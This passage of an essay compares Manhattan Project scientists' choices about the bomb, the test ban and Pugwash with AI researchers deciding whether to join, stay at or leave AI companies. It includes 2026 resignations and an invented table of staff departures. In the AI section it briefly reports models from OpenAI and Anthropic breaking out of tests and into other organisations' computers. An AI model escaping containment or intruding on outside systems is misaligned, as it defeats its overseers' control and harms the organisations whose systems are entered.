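The opposing view is that Oppenheimer lost his clearance because he had lied to security officers. *The Oppenheimer Case*, a 1954 magazine essay, describes the most serious episode. In 1943 he reported that George Eltenton, a chemist with access to the Soviet consulate, had used an intermediary to seek information from the project. He said the intermediary had approached three people. In fact the intermediary was his friend Haakon Chevalier, who had approached only Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer named Chevalier only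 when Groves said he would order him to, and he did not then correct the rest of the story. He had also supported letting Rossi Lomanitz, a former student whom officials suspected of being a Communist, return to atomic work.

These were real offences in a secret project, and a junior employee might have lost his clearance for less. Groves, who had insisted on hiring him in 1943, testified that he would not clear him under the 1954 rules. The majority of the commissioners said they based their decision on defects in his character and on his associations, not on his opinions about the hydrogen bomb. They noted that he had visited Chevalier in Paris as recently as December 1953.

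Most of this was already known in 1947, however, when the AEC reviewed his file, including the Chevalier story, and cleared him. Between then and 1953 he had given his advice on the hydrogen bomb, and Strauss, who had opposed that advice, had become chairman. The commissioners' explanation is also hard to reconcile with the hearing, where Robb spent hours on what the annex had meant and how unanimous the committee had been. East Carolina University's *New Evidence in the Case of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2015) reports that when the government published the full transcript in 2014, scholars told the New York Times that the newly released testimony tended to exonerate him. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision in December 2022, according to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*. She found the process flawed but did not judge whether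 he deserved a clearance.

The other men who signed the annexes are the best comparison with Oppenheimer. Conant became the American high commissioner in Germany in 1953. Rabi, who had called the weapon evil, succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman. Both kept their clearances despite opposing the bomb, just as Oppenheimer had kept his in 1947 despite his record. The combination probably ruined him, because his advice made powerful enemies and his record gave them something to use against him.

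## What insiders and outsiders achieved in arms control

Oppenheimer's most ambitious attempt at arms control came in 1946, while the government still trusted him. He was the leading scientist in a group of consultants, chaired by Lilienthal, that drafted a plan for the State Department. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. Individual countries would keep only activities too harmless to need much inspection. If a government seized a plant on its territory, the others would find out long before it had a bomb.

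Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added that no great power could veto the punishment of a violator, and that the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted every country to renounce and destroy the weapons first. By the end of the year the talks were deadlocked.

The consultants had better access than the Scientific Panel of 1945, since they wrote the first draft of the policy, but they could not stop Baruch from changing it. His changes gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he would probably not have let foreigners run Soviet plants on any terms.

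Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, find that American policy from then on had two conflicting aims, to stay ahead in nuclear weapons and to bring them under control. The campaign for a test ban divided the scientists between the same two aims.

### The "clean" bomb

A ban on nuclear tests was a smaller aim than international control. It would make new weapon designs hard to trust, because they would be untested, and it would end the radioactive fallout that tests spread around the world. Public alarm had grown since 1954, when fallout from the 15-megaton American Bravo test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling started an appeal for a complete ban. According to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, 2,000 American scientists signed it within two weeks, and 11,000 scientists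 worldwide within a few months.

On 24 June 1957, while American diplomats in London were proposing a temporary halt to tests, Lawrence, Teller and a colleague, Mark Mills, met President Eisenhower and Strauss at the White House. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Test Ban* (1957), they said the United States could already build a hydrogen bomb with 95 per cent less fallout, and that further work would make the rest negligible. They strongly implied that this work would take four or five more years of tests. Two days later Eisenhower predicted "an absolutely clean bomb", according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*.

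The idea had a technical basis. Most of the dangerous fallout from a hydrogen bomb comes from fission, much of it in a uranium jacket around the fusion fuel. Replacing the uranium with lead makes the explosion smaller and much less radioactive, but it can still destroy a city. The federation's chapter at Los Alamos, which had more than 50 members, sent Eisenhower a statement regretting the three men's remarks. It said that the important choice was between a world with nuclear war and a world without it, not between clean and dirty bombs.

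It is hard to say how much the meeting delayed a ban. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, urged Eisenhower not to change course, and the President told reporters that he would still try to negotiate a ban under strict conditions. The London talks collapsed in September because the United States would not stop testing without wider disarmament, including an end to making nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union would not accept that link. But Teller and Lawrence had given Eisenhower a humane reason to keep testing, and he had few advisers who could tell him what was wrong with it. According to Strauss's *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (1957), Eisenhower would not decide that August about the next test series or the disarmament talks until he had heard from Strauss.

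### A second source of advice

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Eisenhower responded by appointing James Killian as his special assistant for science and establishing the President's Science Advisory Committee in the White House. Bethe, Rabi and York advised the President through the committee. So did George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had led the work at Los Alamos on the explosives that compressed the plutonium bomb's core. He succeeded Killian in 1959.

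Their clearances gave these men access to information that outsiders such as Pauling lacked, including the results of American tests, intelligence on Soviet tests, and the performance of the secret system for detecting them. Their experience also made them hard to dismiss as naive. When Livermore claimed to need more tests, York could judge the claim because he had run the laboratory.

In early 1958 Bethe chaired a panel on whether the United States could detect Soviet tests. Its report was secret, but Jacobson and Stein infer its main conclusions: the existing American system could easily detect large explosions in the atmosphere, but detecting small tests would require an international network of stations, as well as aircraft to collect radioactive debris. These findings made a ban look practical, which mattered because the Senate was unlikely to approve a treaty that nobody could check.

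Bethe's panel supplied the technical case for a policy that Secretary of State Dulles already favored. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* includes a draft statement from 1958 in which Eisenhower would have announced a two-year halt after that summer's tests. He never made the statement, but in June Dulles told Strauss that he wanted to remain free to suspend testing, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958). Eisenhower acted on Dulles's advice alone when he invited the Soviet Union to a conference of experts on detection.

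### The conference of experts

The conference opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958. Strauss had recommended Teller for the Western delegation, but met so much resistance that he proposed Lawrence instead. The chairman, James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had a reputation for neutrality, and the third American delegate, the physicist Robert Bacher, somewhat favoured a ban. Bethe went as an adviser. The Americans had little more than five weeks to prepare. Their only diplomats were junior advisers, while the Soviet side included Semen Tsarapkin, a leading diplomat.

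Underground tests were hard to identify because they may release no radioactive debris and seismographs also record earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, so every seismic station should record a push first, whereas in an earthquake some stations usually record a pull first. This difference is useful only when the first movement is clear, which it often isn't in small shocks.

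The Americans had set off only one bomb deep underground, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of September 1957. Some stations within about 650 miles detected it. So did one in Fairbanks, Alaska, about 2,350 miles away, although its staff might not have noticed the signal if they hadn't known the test was coming. Investigators who knew exactly where the bomb had gone off still needed more than two months to find radioactive material from it. When a Senate subcommittee asked 35 earth scientists whether monitors could detect underground tests, their answers contradicted one another.

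In August the experts nevertheless agreed that a network of about 180 stations could monitor a ban on all but the smallest underground tests. Eisenhower then proposed negotiations and a one-year suspension. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing that autumn and did not resume for nearly three years.

The experts had been too optimistic. Seismologists revised the magnitude of the Rainier explosion from 4.25 to 4.1. This was a serious change because smaller earthquakes are much more common, so monitors would have to distinguish tests from many more of them. Data from further American tests in October 1958 also lowered estimates of what the network could do. Jacobson and Stein suspect that the President's scientists had let their hopes for a more orderly world affect their technical advice. They add that senior officials had spent little time on detection.

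### What Teller did with the same credentials

Teller attacked the agreement at its weakest point, the detection of underground tests. In December 1958 he told Strauss that the scientists at Geneva had been wrong about these tests and that the negotiations would end in a treaty very harmful to the United States, according to Strauss's *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (1958). Teller had a good case about the seismology, but the danger of the remaining uncertainty depended on how much a country could gain from a few small secret tests, which seismology could not settle.

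In early 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist who had written a book with Teller defending nuclear tests, found a method, later known as decoupling, for cheating on a test ban. A bomb exploded in a very large underground cavity would spread its pressure over a wide area of rock instead of crushing the rock next to it, so the seismic signal would be much weaker. Bethe checked the theory, accepted it and presented it to Soviet scientists in Geneva, although it damaged the case for the treaty he wanted.

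Despite their scientific training, American and Soviet experts disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and how to interpret data (Barth 1998, *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*). In June 1960, Secretary of State Christian Herter told a meeting of officials that he regretted Moscow's decision to disavow its own scientists' statements about joint research on detection, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

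The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, blamed the lack of a treaty in 1960 on the American "'big hole' obsession", the fear that the Soviets could hide tests in large underground cavities. He said it had led Washington to demand too many inspections. He was right that the theory did much to prevent a treaty, although he left out the Soviet capture of an American spy-plane pilot that May, which wrecked a summit meeting. Supporters of a treaty had to satisfy the President, several departments and two-thirds of the Senate, while Teller only had to maintain enough doubt to prevent agreement. The same access to government therefore helped him more than it helped Bethe, who wanted a treaty.

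The advisers had made this easier by presenting the ban as a question of detection, so each new finding about earthquakes became a reason to wait. Jacobson and Stein also note that officials who disliked the idea of a ban could delay it by demanding an enormous control organisation instead of opposing it openly.

### From the moratorium to the treaty

The Soviet Union broke the moratorium in August 1961 and carried out about 50 tests within three months, including the largest ever, at 58 megatons. Bethe chaired a panel that studied the results. In January 1962 he said publicly that a test ban was "no longer a desirable goal to pursue" and that the United States should test the designs its laboratories had ready. The Soviet tests seem to have persuaded him, since they were new evidence for anyone and he gave his reasons in public. His change of position also meant that the best-known supporter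 of a ban inside the government was now arguing for tests.

Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, opposed new tests in the atmosphere, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted them. Kennedy authorised them in March 1962, but only where an underground test would not do, and with as little fallout as possible. On the day of the announcement, Teller published a book in which he called fallout "not worth worrying about". Jacobson and Stein observe that the two sides largely agreed on the science of fallout but disagreed about how much a small risk to a very large number of people mattered morally.

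In August 1963 the three powers signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, so the argument about seismographs and inspectors no longer blocked an agreement. Teller testified against the treaty, but the Senate approved it 80 to 19.

The treaty removed most of the fallout from new tests, though France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. It did much less to slow the development of weapons. Between the treaty and 1966, the United States tested underground almost ten times as often as the Soviet Union. Some officials had wanted this from the beginning. A July 1958 paper published by the U.S. State Department (1958) proposed banning fallout beyond the test site so that the United States could keep developing tactical weapons, clean weapons and lighter warheads for missiles. A treaty against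 all nuclear tests followed only in 1996 and has never come into force.

Advisers such as Bethe had wanted a complete ban but got only a partial one. The moratorium had no formal treaty behind it, but while it lasted it may have restrained the weapons laboratories more than the partial ban did. Jacobson and Stein write that the laboratories' skills and morale seem to have declined, and that the United States managed only nine underground explosions in 1961.

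### Pugwash, Szilard and the public campaigns

Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944, worked on arms control from outside government. In July 1957 he helped bring 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War to Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and he ran the conferences that followed for many years. Participants came as individuals and usually spoke off the record, so a Soviet physicist could listen to an American argument without having to defend his government. He could then take the argument home to people who might listen to him.

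Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025), a sympathetic account, reports that many people credit Pugwash with laying the foundations for the 1963 treaty and several later ones. The Nobel committee split the 1995 Peace Prize equally between Rotblat and Pugwash. According to the citation quoted in Holdren's *Retrospective* (2005), the prize was for their "efforts" to reduce the role of nuclear arms, rather than for results.

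The best case for Pugwash's influence concerns missile defence. According to Pugwash (2025), a Soviet-American group met after the conferences from 1961 to 1975. The Americans convinced the Soviet scientists that missile defences would be counterproductive, and the Soviet scientists convinced their leaders. In the United States, scientists had criticised the Army's planned system because an enemy could easily defeat it. Congress began to listen when the Army decided to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities and residents objected. The two countries agreed to limit such defences in 1972. Pugwash is not a neutral judge of its own work, but it at least explains how the idea reached Soviet leaders, and it gives the suburban residents much of the credit.

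Szilard preferred to approach leaders directly. In October 1960 he talked with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for about two hours in New York. Khrushchev liked his suggestion of a direct communications link between Moscow and Washington. The two governments set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had shown how slowly urgent messages travelled. Other people had also proposed the link. Szilard may have made Khrushchev readier to agree, but the hotline can't be called his achievement.

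In 1962 Leo Szilard founded the organisation that became the Council for a Livable World. It asked supporters to donate to Senate candidates who favoured arms control. The Senate votes on treaties, and every state elects two senators, whatever its population, so a small donation could have a large effect in a state with few people. That year the organisation supported George McGovern in South Dakota, who won by only 597 votes, so the money may well have decided the result. However, the Senate approved the test ban with 14 votes to spare, so McGovern's vote was not needed.

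Support for the outside campaigns extended beyond scientists. The Federation of American Scientists listed appeals in 1957 from the Japanese government, the World Council of Churches and British trade unions with more than eight million members. These groups mostly stressed the danger to health, while the federation put more emphasis on the hope that a test ban would lead to further agreements. The 1963 treaty addressed the public's concern better than the federation's, because it moved testing out of the air but did little to limit the bombs themselves. When the fallout stopped, the campaigners lost their most effective issue.

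### Where historians disagree

In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista makes the strongest claim for contacts across the Iron Curtain, arguing that they influenced Soviet decisions under several leaders. A common view is that their effect was negligible. The *Physics Today* review of the book calls his argument powerful and notes that he follows Khrushchev's changing approach to the test ban in great detail. This evidence is important because Khrushchev's agreement was as necessary as Kennedy's, and few American accounts could explain why he gave it.

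Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, also write of Pugwash's impact in many countries. *Pugwash in the 21st Century* more cautiously calls its impact on world politics "modest", although it describes the Cold War as a period of significant achievement. Chen (2019), in *Transnational Scientific Communities Facilitate Cooperation in the International Nuclear Regime*, finds statistical evidence that scientific contact and intergovernmental cooperation reinforce each other. If so, counting the treaties that followed Pugwash meetings will exaggerate the meetings' effect, because governments whose relations are already improving also let their scientists travel.

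Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, gives most of the credit to mass protest, which he thinks forced governments into restraint they would not have chosen. Some of what Jacobson and Stein report supports him. Kennedy and Macmillan worried about public opinion even when they decided to test, and in 1962 people in government who opposed atmospheric tests used public opposition as one of their arguments. But both leaders went ahead with the tests that year.

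Historians also disagree about how the insiders used their position. According to a summary, Bridger's *Scientists at War* shows that Eisenhower's and Kennedy's advisers went beyond technical assessments and made an impassioned moral case for a test ban. Paul Rubinson puts more emphasis on the pressure to sound moderate and technical. He thinks the government accepted scientists who argued this way and marginalised those, like Pauling, who did not, so access narrowed what scientists were prepared to say.

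The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records a 1959 meeting at which Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, told Eisenhower that science had an obligation to bring about a better life. Land also complained that when scientists raised arms control with the military, they were suspected of being "soft", even if they had made great contributions to weapons. The advisers could make the moral case to the President in private, but they asked him to approve more technical study of arms control.

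### The argument for staying inside

A scientist who wanted arms control and kept his clearance could defend the decision with three premises:

1. Access to officials gives a scientist influence over policy.
2. He can keep that influence while disagreeing with the government.
3. The good he does with it exceeds the help he gives to weapons work.

The first premise holds only when someone in power wants the advice. At the 1959 meeting Eisenhower recalled that he had thought of stopping atmospheric tests three or four years earlier and had met enormous resistance. The science advisers helped because they gave him expert support for something he already favoured. The consultants of 1946 had no such ally in Baruch. Jacobson and Stein think there might never have been a treaty without Kennedy's leadership. If they are right, the President's own wishes mattered more than how many scientists he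 met.

Scientists could, within limits, oppose the government on a major question and still advise it later. Bethe and Rabi had opposed the hydrogen bomb and were advising the President eight years later. But Bethe had gone on to help build it, and Oppenheimer's hearing in 1954 had shown what could happen to an adviser with powerful enemies and a vulnerable past. Officials also penalised strong views on the other side, as when they kept Teller off the Geneva delegation. Teller kept his influence through Strauss, Livermore and the press, but a scientist with fewer allies might have had to choose between an official position and his opinions.

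The third premise is the hardest to test, because it requires comparing the scientist with whoever would have taken their place. If Bethe had refused to return to weapons work in 1950, the hydrogen bomb might have come somewhat later, but the idea that made it work came from Teller and Ulam. If he had then lacked the standing to chair the 1958 panel, Killian could have asked Bacher, who also leaned towards a ban. Bethe's choice therefore did less harm and less good than it first appears, and nobody can say with confidence which was greater.

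York's balance looks worse. He spent six years building a second weapons laboratory, which outlasted his time in government and went on designing bombs. He later became a valuable critic. In 1964 he and Wiesner argued in *Scientific American* that the two powers were growing stronger and less secure at the same time, and that technology offered no way out. The article carried weight partly because York had run Livermore. But a young physicist who joined a weapons laboratory in order to earn that kind of authority would have been doing certain harm, by his own standards, for the sake of an uncertain benefit decades later. (York himself had joined for other reasons.)

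The argument is stronger for giving advice than for designing weapons. A member of the President's committee needed a clearance, and past weapons work helped, but he did not have to help build another bomb to keep his seat. A veteran of the wartime project could offer his experience with little further compromise.

We could not tell how much difference the scientists made even if we had a complete record of what they said. By 1963 both powers had learned most of what they wanted from atmospheric tests, both wanted to hold back China's nuclear programme, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened their leaders. Satellites and better seismographs had also made it easier to watch the Soviet Union from outside. Any of these might have produced a treaty without Pugwash or the President's committee. Jacobson and Stein add that the United States never learned what Moscow would have accepted earlier,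 because it never made a generous enough offer, so we cannot tell whether better advice in 1958 would have brought a wider ban.

The insider and outsider routes also depended on each other. Wiesner attended a Pugwash conference in Moscow in late 1960, shortly before he became Kennedy's adviser. Kistiakowsky stopped advising the Pentagon to protest the Vietnam War, and in the 1970s he became chairman of the Council for a Livable World, where much of his value came from his years in the White House.

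## Lessons for AI researchers on joining, staying and leaving

Many AI researchers believe the technology they work on is dangerous, and they often cite the Manhattan Project when they argue about whether to join a company, stay in it or leave. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, a December 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, concludes that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a profound responsibility. The events of 1945 support the claim about responsibility better than the claim about influence. Three narrower lessons are easier to test: researchers should check that the race is real, decide beforehand what would make them stop, and not expect to change much by leaving alone.

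### The reasons builders give

In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) asks why people at frontier AI companies keep building something they think might destroy civilisation. He looks for an answer in Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and finds that the physicists' reasons resembled those of AI developers.

One reason given for working on the bomb was that nobody can stop science. Rhodes writes that the scientific method does not filter for benevolence, and Oppenheimer said that people find the deep things in science because it is possible to find them. Tallarita points out that if this is right, it is useless to ask whether anyone should build the weapon. But the argument applies better to discoveries than to factories, since the physics was the same in Germany and the United States and only the United States built the plants.

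Another reason was that an enemy would build the bomb first. Frisch and Peierls argued this about Germany in 1940. Tallarita also quotes Chadwick, who realised in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was inevitable and that "some country" would make one. Chadwick began taking sleeping pills and still took them every night 28 years later. Unlike Rotblat's reason, his did not depend on Germany, so Germany's defeat could not remove it. Chadwick kept leading the British team when Rotblat left.

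Tallarita also mentions national prestige, which better explains why governments want such weapons than why a physicist would work on them. His last parallel is disbelief. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever controlled atomic energy could destroy the earth, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would. Tallarita admits to something similar. He read a book about the dangers of superintelligence in 2015 and has warned his friends ever since, but it has not changed any important decision in his life.

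He concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will very probably build it. His evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because it comes from a book about the people who made the bomb, which will mostly contain reasons for making it. The reasons he lists did not convince Meitner, Born or Rasetti, who knew the same physics and declined to work on the bomb.

### Check that the race is real, and keep checking

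In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, compared Szilard with Daniel Ellsberg, the American analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Both men thought they were in a race with a totalitarian enemy. Ellsberg first worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, in the summer of 1958. Secret estimates at the time predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. He worked seventy-hour weeks and turned down the generous pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect it. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four missiles, when the United States had about forty.

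Belfield argues that both efforts mainly brought dangerous weapons forward, the atomic bomb by perhaps a decade. He fears that AI researchers will make the same mistake about China. He advises them to be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they call for a sprint or join one. They could, for example, track where talented people go, who has computing power, and whether researchers have suddenly stopped publishing.

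The figure of a decade is a guess that assumes the physicists' support was decisive. *Before there was Oppenheimer there was Vannevar Bush* (Blank, 2023) lists their lobbying as only one of three causes of the American bomb. The others were Bush's success in organising the work and winning Roosevelt's approval, and the government's willingness to give the project priority access to industry.

Belfield concedes that the physicists were arguably right to act on what they knew. No check open to Szilard in 1940 would have shown that Germany would give up on the bomb. A check in December 1944 would have, but Groves was trying to keep that news from the scientists. The useful part of the lesson is therefore to keep checking, which researchers can do only if their employer doesn't control all the evidence.

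Ellsberg had more information than almost anyone outside the government, but secret estimates of a missile gap misled him. "My clearances had been my undoing," he wrote. He was persuaded by the estimates rather than absorbed by the institution, since they would have alarmed any outsider who believed them. But no outsider could examine them, and officials sidelined the Army's and Navy's doubts about the gap. An insider who can't publish such evidence can at least find out who has seen it and disagrees.

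The hydrogen bomb is the best counterexample. *Notes on Dark Sun*, an essay on Rhodes's second volume, argues that this later race is closer to AI, because the United States had a real rival and each side expected the technology to give the other an advantage. A physicist who managed to learn the truth in 1950 would have found that Soviet scientists were already working on fusion weapons. But that would not have settled whether to join. Most of Oppenheimer's committee thought atomic bombs could deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb, so they did not believe the country had to win even a real race.

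AI companies can see much more of their rivals' work than the physicists in Chicago, who could not look up Heisenberg's results. In November 2026, Zvi reported in his weekly newsletter (*AI #195*) that OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on one combined index of test results and was three points behind on another. He also covered Alibaba's Qwen4 Max and new models from Google. But a published model shows only what a company could do some months ago, not what it has kept back or whether it would slow down if others did.

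That last question matters more in AI than whether the race exists, because the racers respond to one another. Los Alamos did not speed up Germany's uranium research, but AI companies have multiplied partly because their founders distrusted the existing ones. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, a conversation with Yascha Mounk, the journalist recalls that DeepMind's two scientific founders met at a lecture on safety, that OpenAI's founders then wanted to be safer than DeepMind, and that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not safe enough. A researcher who joins the newest company because there is a race also adds a little to the competitive pressure on everyone else.

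### Decide beforehand what would make you stop

Rotblat stopped when his reason for joining no longer applied. Feynman did not notice that his own reason had lapsed, and Wilson found a new reason but kept working after that one had lapsed too. These careers suggest that researchers should write down when they would stop before they join, because the job may later influence their answer.

AI has no equivalent of Germany's surrender. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, attributes to his former colleagues a reason close to Chadwick's. According to a Turkish translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must build the technology themselves. Defeating one rival would not end that argument, because another company or country could take its place.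 Only an agreement covering all of them, or one developer's final victory, would end it.

An end point in AI therefore has to be something the researcher's own employer does. Choosing that event is hard. Suppose an OpenAI employee had resolved to leave if the company released a model that had failed its safety tests. She would still have been there in October 2026, because OpenAI shelved the launch of such a model. If she had resolved to leave when one of the company's models broke out of a test and got into real computers, she would have left that summer. She could have moved to Anthropic, but its models did the same thing at about the same time.

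The best evidence against the lesson is that people have set clear conditions and then ignored them. Fermi wanted the United States to seek a joint pledge before it developed the hydrogen bomb. Truman never sought one, but Fermi worked on the bomb anyway. In 2018 DeepMind, its co-founder Demis Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean pledged not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement that Google had dropped its own ban on AI for weapons and surveillance. He then told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles".

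Those quotations come from *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* by Alex Turner, a former research scientist at DeepMind who thinks Google's later contract with the Pentagon broke the pledge. He proposes three honest options for someone who has signed a pledge: explain how staying is consistent with it, explain why they no longer hold it, or quit. This is a better rule than automatic resignation. A physicist who had promised himself to stop when Germany lost might have had a good argument in May 1945 for helping to finish the war with Japan. Turner's rule would have let him stay, but he would have had to make that argument to someone. Feynman had no such argument, and the rule would have made him notice that.

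### Three resignations in 2026

Turner had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years. Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, which meant no restriction on autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and ways to oversee them, and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to policy staff. Turner says junior staff reviewed it and senior staff never replied. He also had lunch with Dean, hoping Dean would threaten to resign. Google signed, and Turner found out late at night from a Signal group. He left on 9 June and published his account in July.

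Google disputes part of this. A spokesperson said the company had been receptive to Turner's ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*, a Romanian summary of a Business Insider article. The contract states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but this statement is not binding, because the contract gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions, as The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* reports.

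Coxon's objection was much broader. He was 27 and had spent three years on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic. On 8 September he wrote on X that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had found its efforts sincere, but now thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown (Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises the interview in Greek). He urged researchers who stayed to demand different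 conditions instead of telling themselves that it was happening anyway.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in *The Atlantic* at the start of October. He wrote that his colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

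Rotblat had to keep his objection secret, but Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. None of the three had to invent a family reason for leaving, and all named their employer and their objection within weeks.

They were not free to say everything. In a longer version of his essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner says he never quotes anyone's private words without permission, and he tells readers to discount his descriptions of private conversations for that reason. Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press and admit their fears only in private. If he is right, public statements from AI companies understate how worried their staff are, much as the silence at Los Alamos concealed doubts. Nobody censors these people's letters, so they more likely keep quiet because of their careers, loyalty or a fear of sounding foolish.

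Researchers who voice their doubts openly can also show other doubters that they are not alone. In wartime Chicago, Simpson did not know that others shared his doubts. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

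### Leaving alone changes little

Rotblat's departure did not delay the project or change anyone's mind during the war. The number of people who leave, and whether they leave together, could make a difference, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a company has 100 researchers, each doing one unit of work a month, or 1,200 units a year in total. Thirty of them object to the company's plans, and up to twelve of those are willing to resign. A replacement arrives three months after a resignation and is as good as the person who left, but the company can bring in only one new researcher a month. The table shows how much work the company loses in the first year.

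| Who leaves (invented figures) | Work lost without replacements | Work lost with replacements |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher, in January | 12 units (1%) | 3 units (0.25%) |
| Twelve researchers, one at the start of each month | 78 units (6.5%) | 33 units (2.75%) |
| Twelve researchers together, in January | 144 units (12%) | 99 units (8.25%) |

If the company replaces the researchers who leave, it loses three times as much from a joint departure as from the same number of separate ones. This is partly because the people who leave together all go in January. The rest of the difference comes from the limit on hiring. The company has twelve vacancies for the first three months after a joint departure, but never more than three when researchers leave one at a time.

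In every case where the company replaces those who leave, it will have 100 researchers again by the following March. But if none of the twelve newcomers shares the objection, the share of objectors will have fallen from 30 per cent to 18 per cent. Separate departures may therefore change opinion within the company more than they change its output, and in the direction the objectors least want. The same kind of selection took place at Los Alamos in 1946.

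Twelve people who act together can also state a condition for staying, and the company may prefer meeting it to losing them. Groves dropped his plan to make the Los Alamos staff military officers when the scientists he was recruiting objected. They wanted better terms for building the bomb, which were far easier to grant than a change in how the government used it.

Google DeepMind's experience in 2026 looks more like the second row of the table. Another employee circulated a resignation letter in May that cited Google's closer relationship with the military, and Turner left in June. In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned over current military contracts, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the BBC found others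 who had left or were preparing to. These departures brought the contract more publicity, but there is no sign that they changed its terms. People were also leaving for other reasons. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) cites delayed models as well as the fight over defence work, so a manager could easily have missed the protest among the other exits.

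People who leave together need a shared demand, and this year's objectors would have had trouble agreeing on one. Coxon wants the whole industry to slow down, Robinson wants companies to be more careful, and Turner wanted limits on military use. Liguori was concerned about existing contracts rather than speculation about an AI apocalypse.

Leaving as a group can also backfire. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together and by 2021 had started a company they hoped would be safer. They changed the industry more than any single resignation has, but they also created OpenAI's chief rival.

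The example wrongly treats all researchers as equal. Turner thinks Dean, who joined Google near its beginning and was helping to lead its main AI effort, could have stopped the Pentagon deal by threatening to leave. Perhaps he could have, since Google would have found him very hard to replace. But the government had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing similar terms, and the Pentagon would have lost only one of the eight companies that reached agreements with it. Dean announced in August that he was leaving Google, according to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026), three months too late to affect the contract.

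Coxon is the strongest counter-example to this lesson. He was a junior researcher whom Anthropic could replace, yet *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere called for new safety rules after he quit. *Oppenheimer, Inc* (Galloway, 2026) credits his resignation with prompting a former president to comment and the heads of AI companies to call for a slowdown.

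Galloway gives Coxon too much credit for the last of these. In July, two months before Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed a statement that society might need the option of buying time, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. OpenAI and Anthropic had also admitted that summer that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, so people were ready to listen when Coxon spoke. His effect came through publicity and owed almost nothing to the loss of his labour, so the lesson should be amended to say that leaving alone *and in silence* changes little. Even the effect of a public resignation may depend on luck, and resignations will attract less attention as they become more common.

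### Money and the next job

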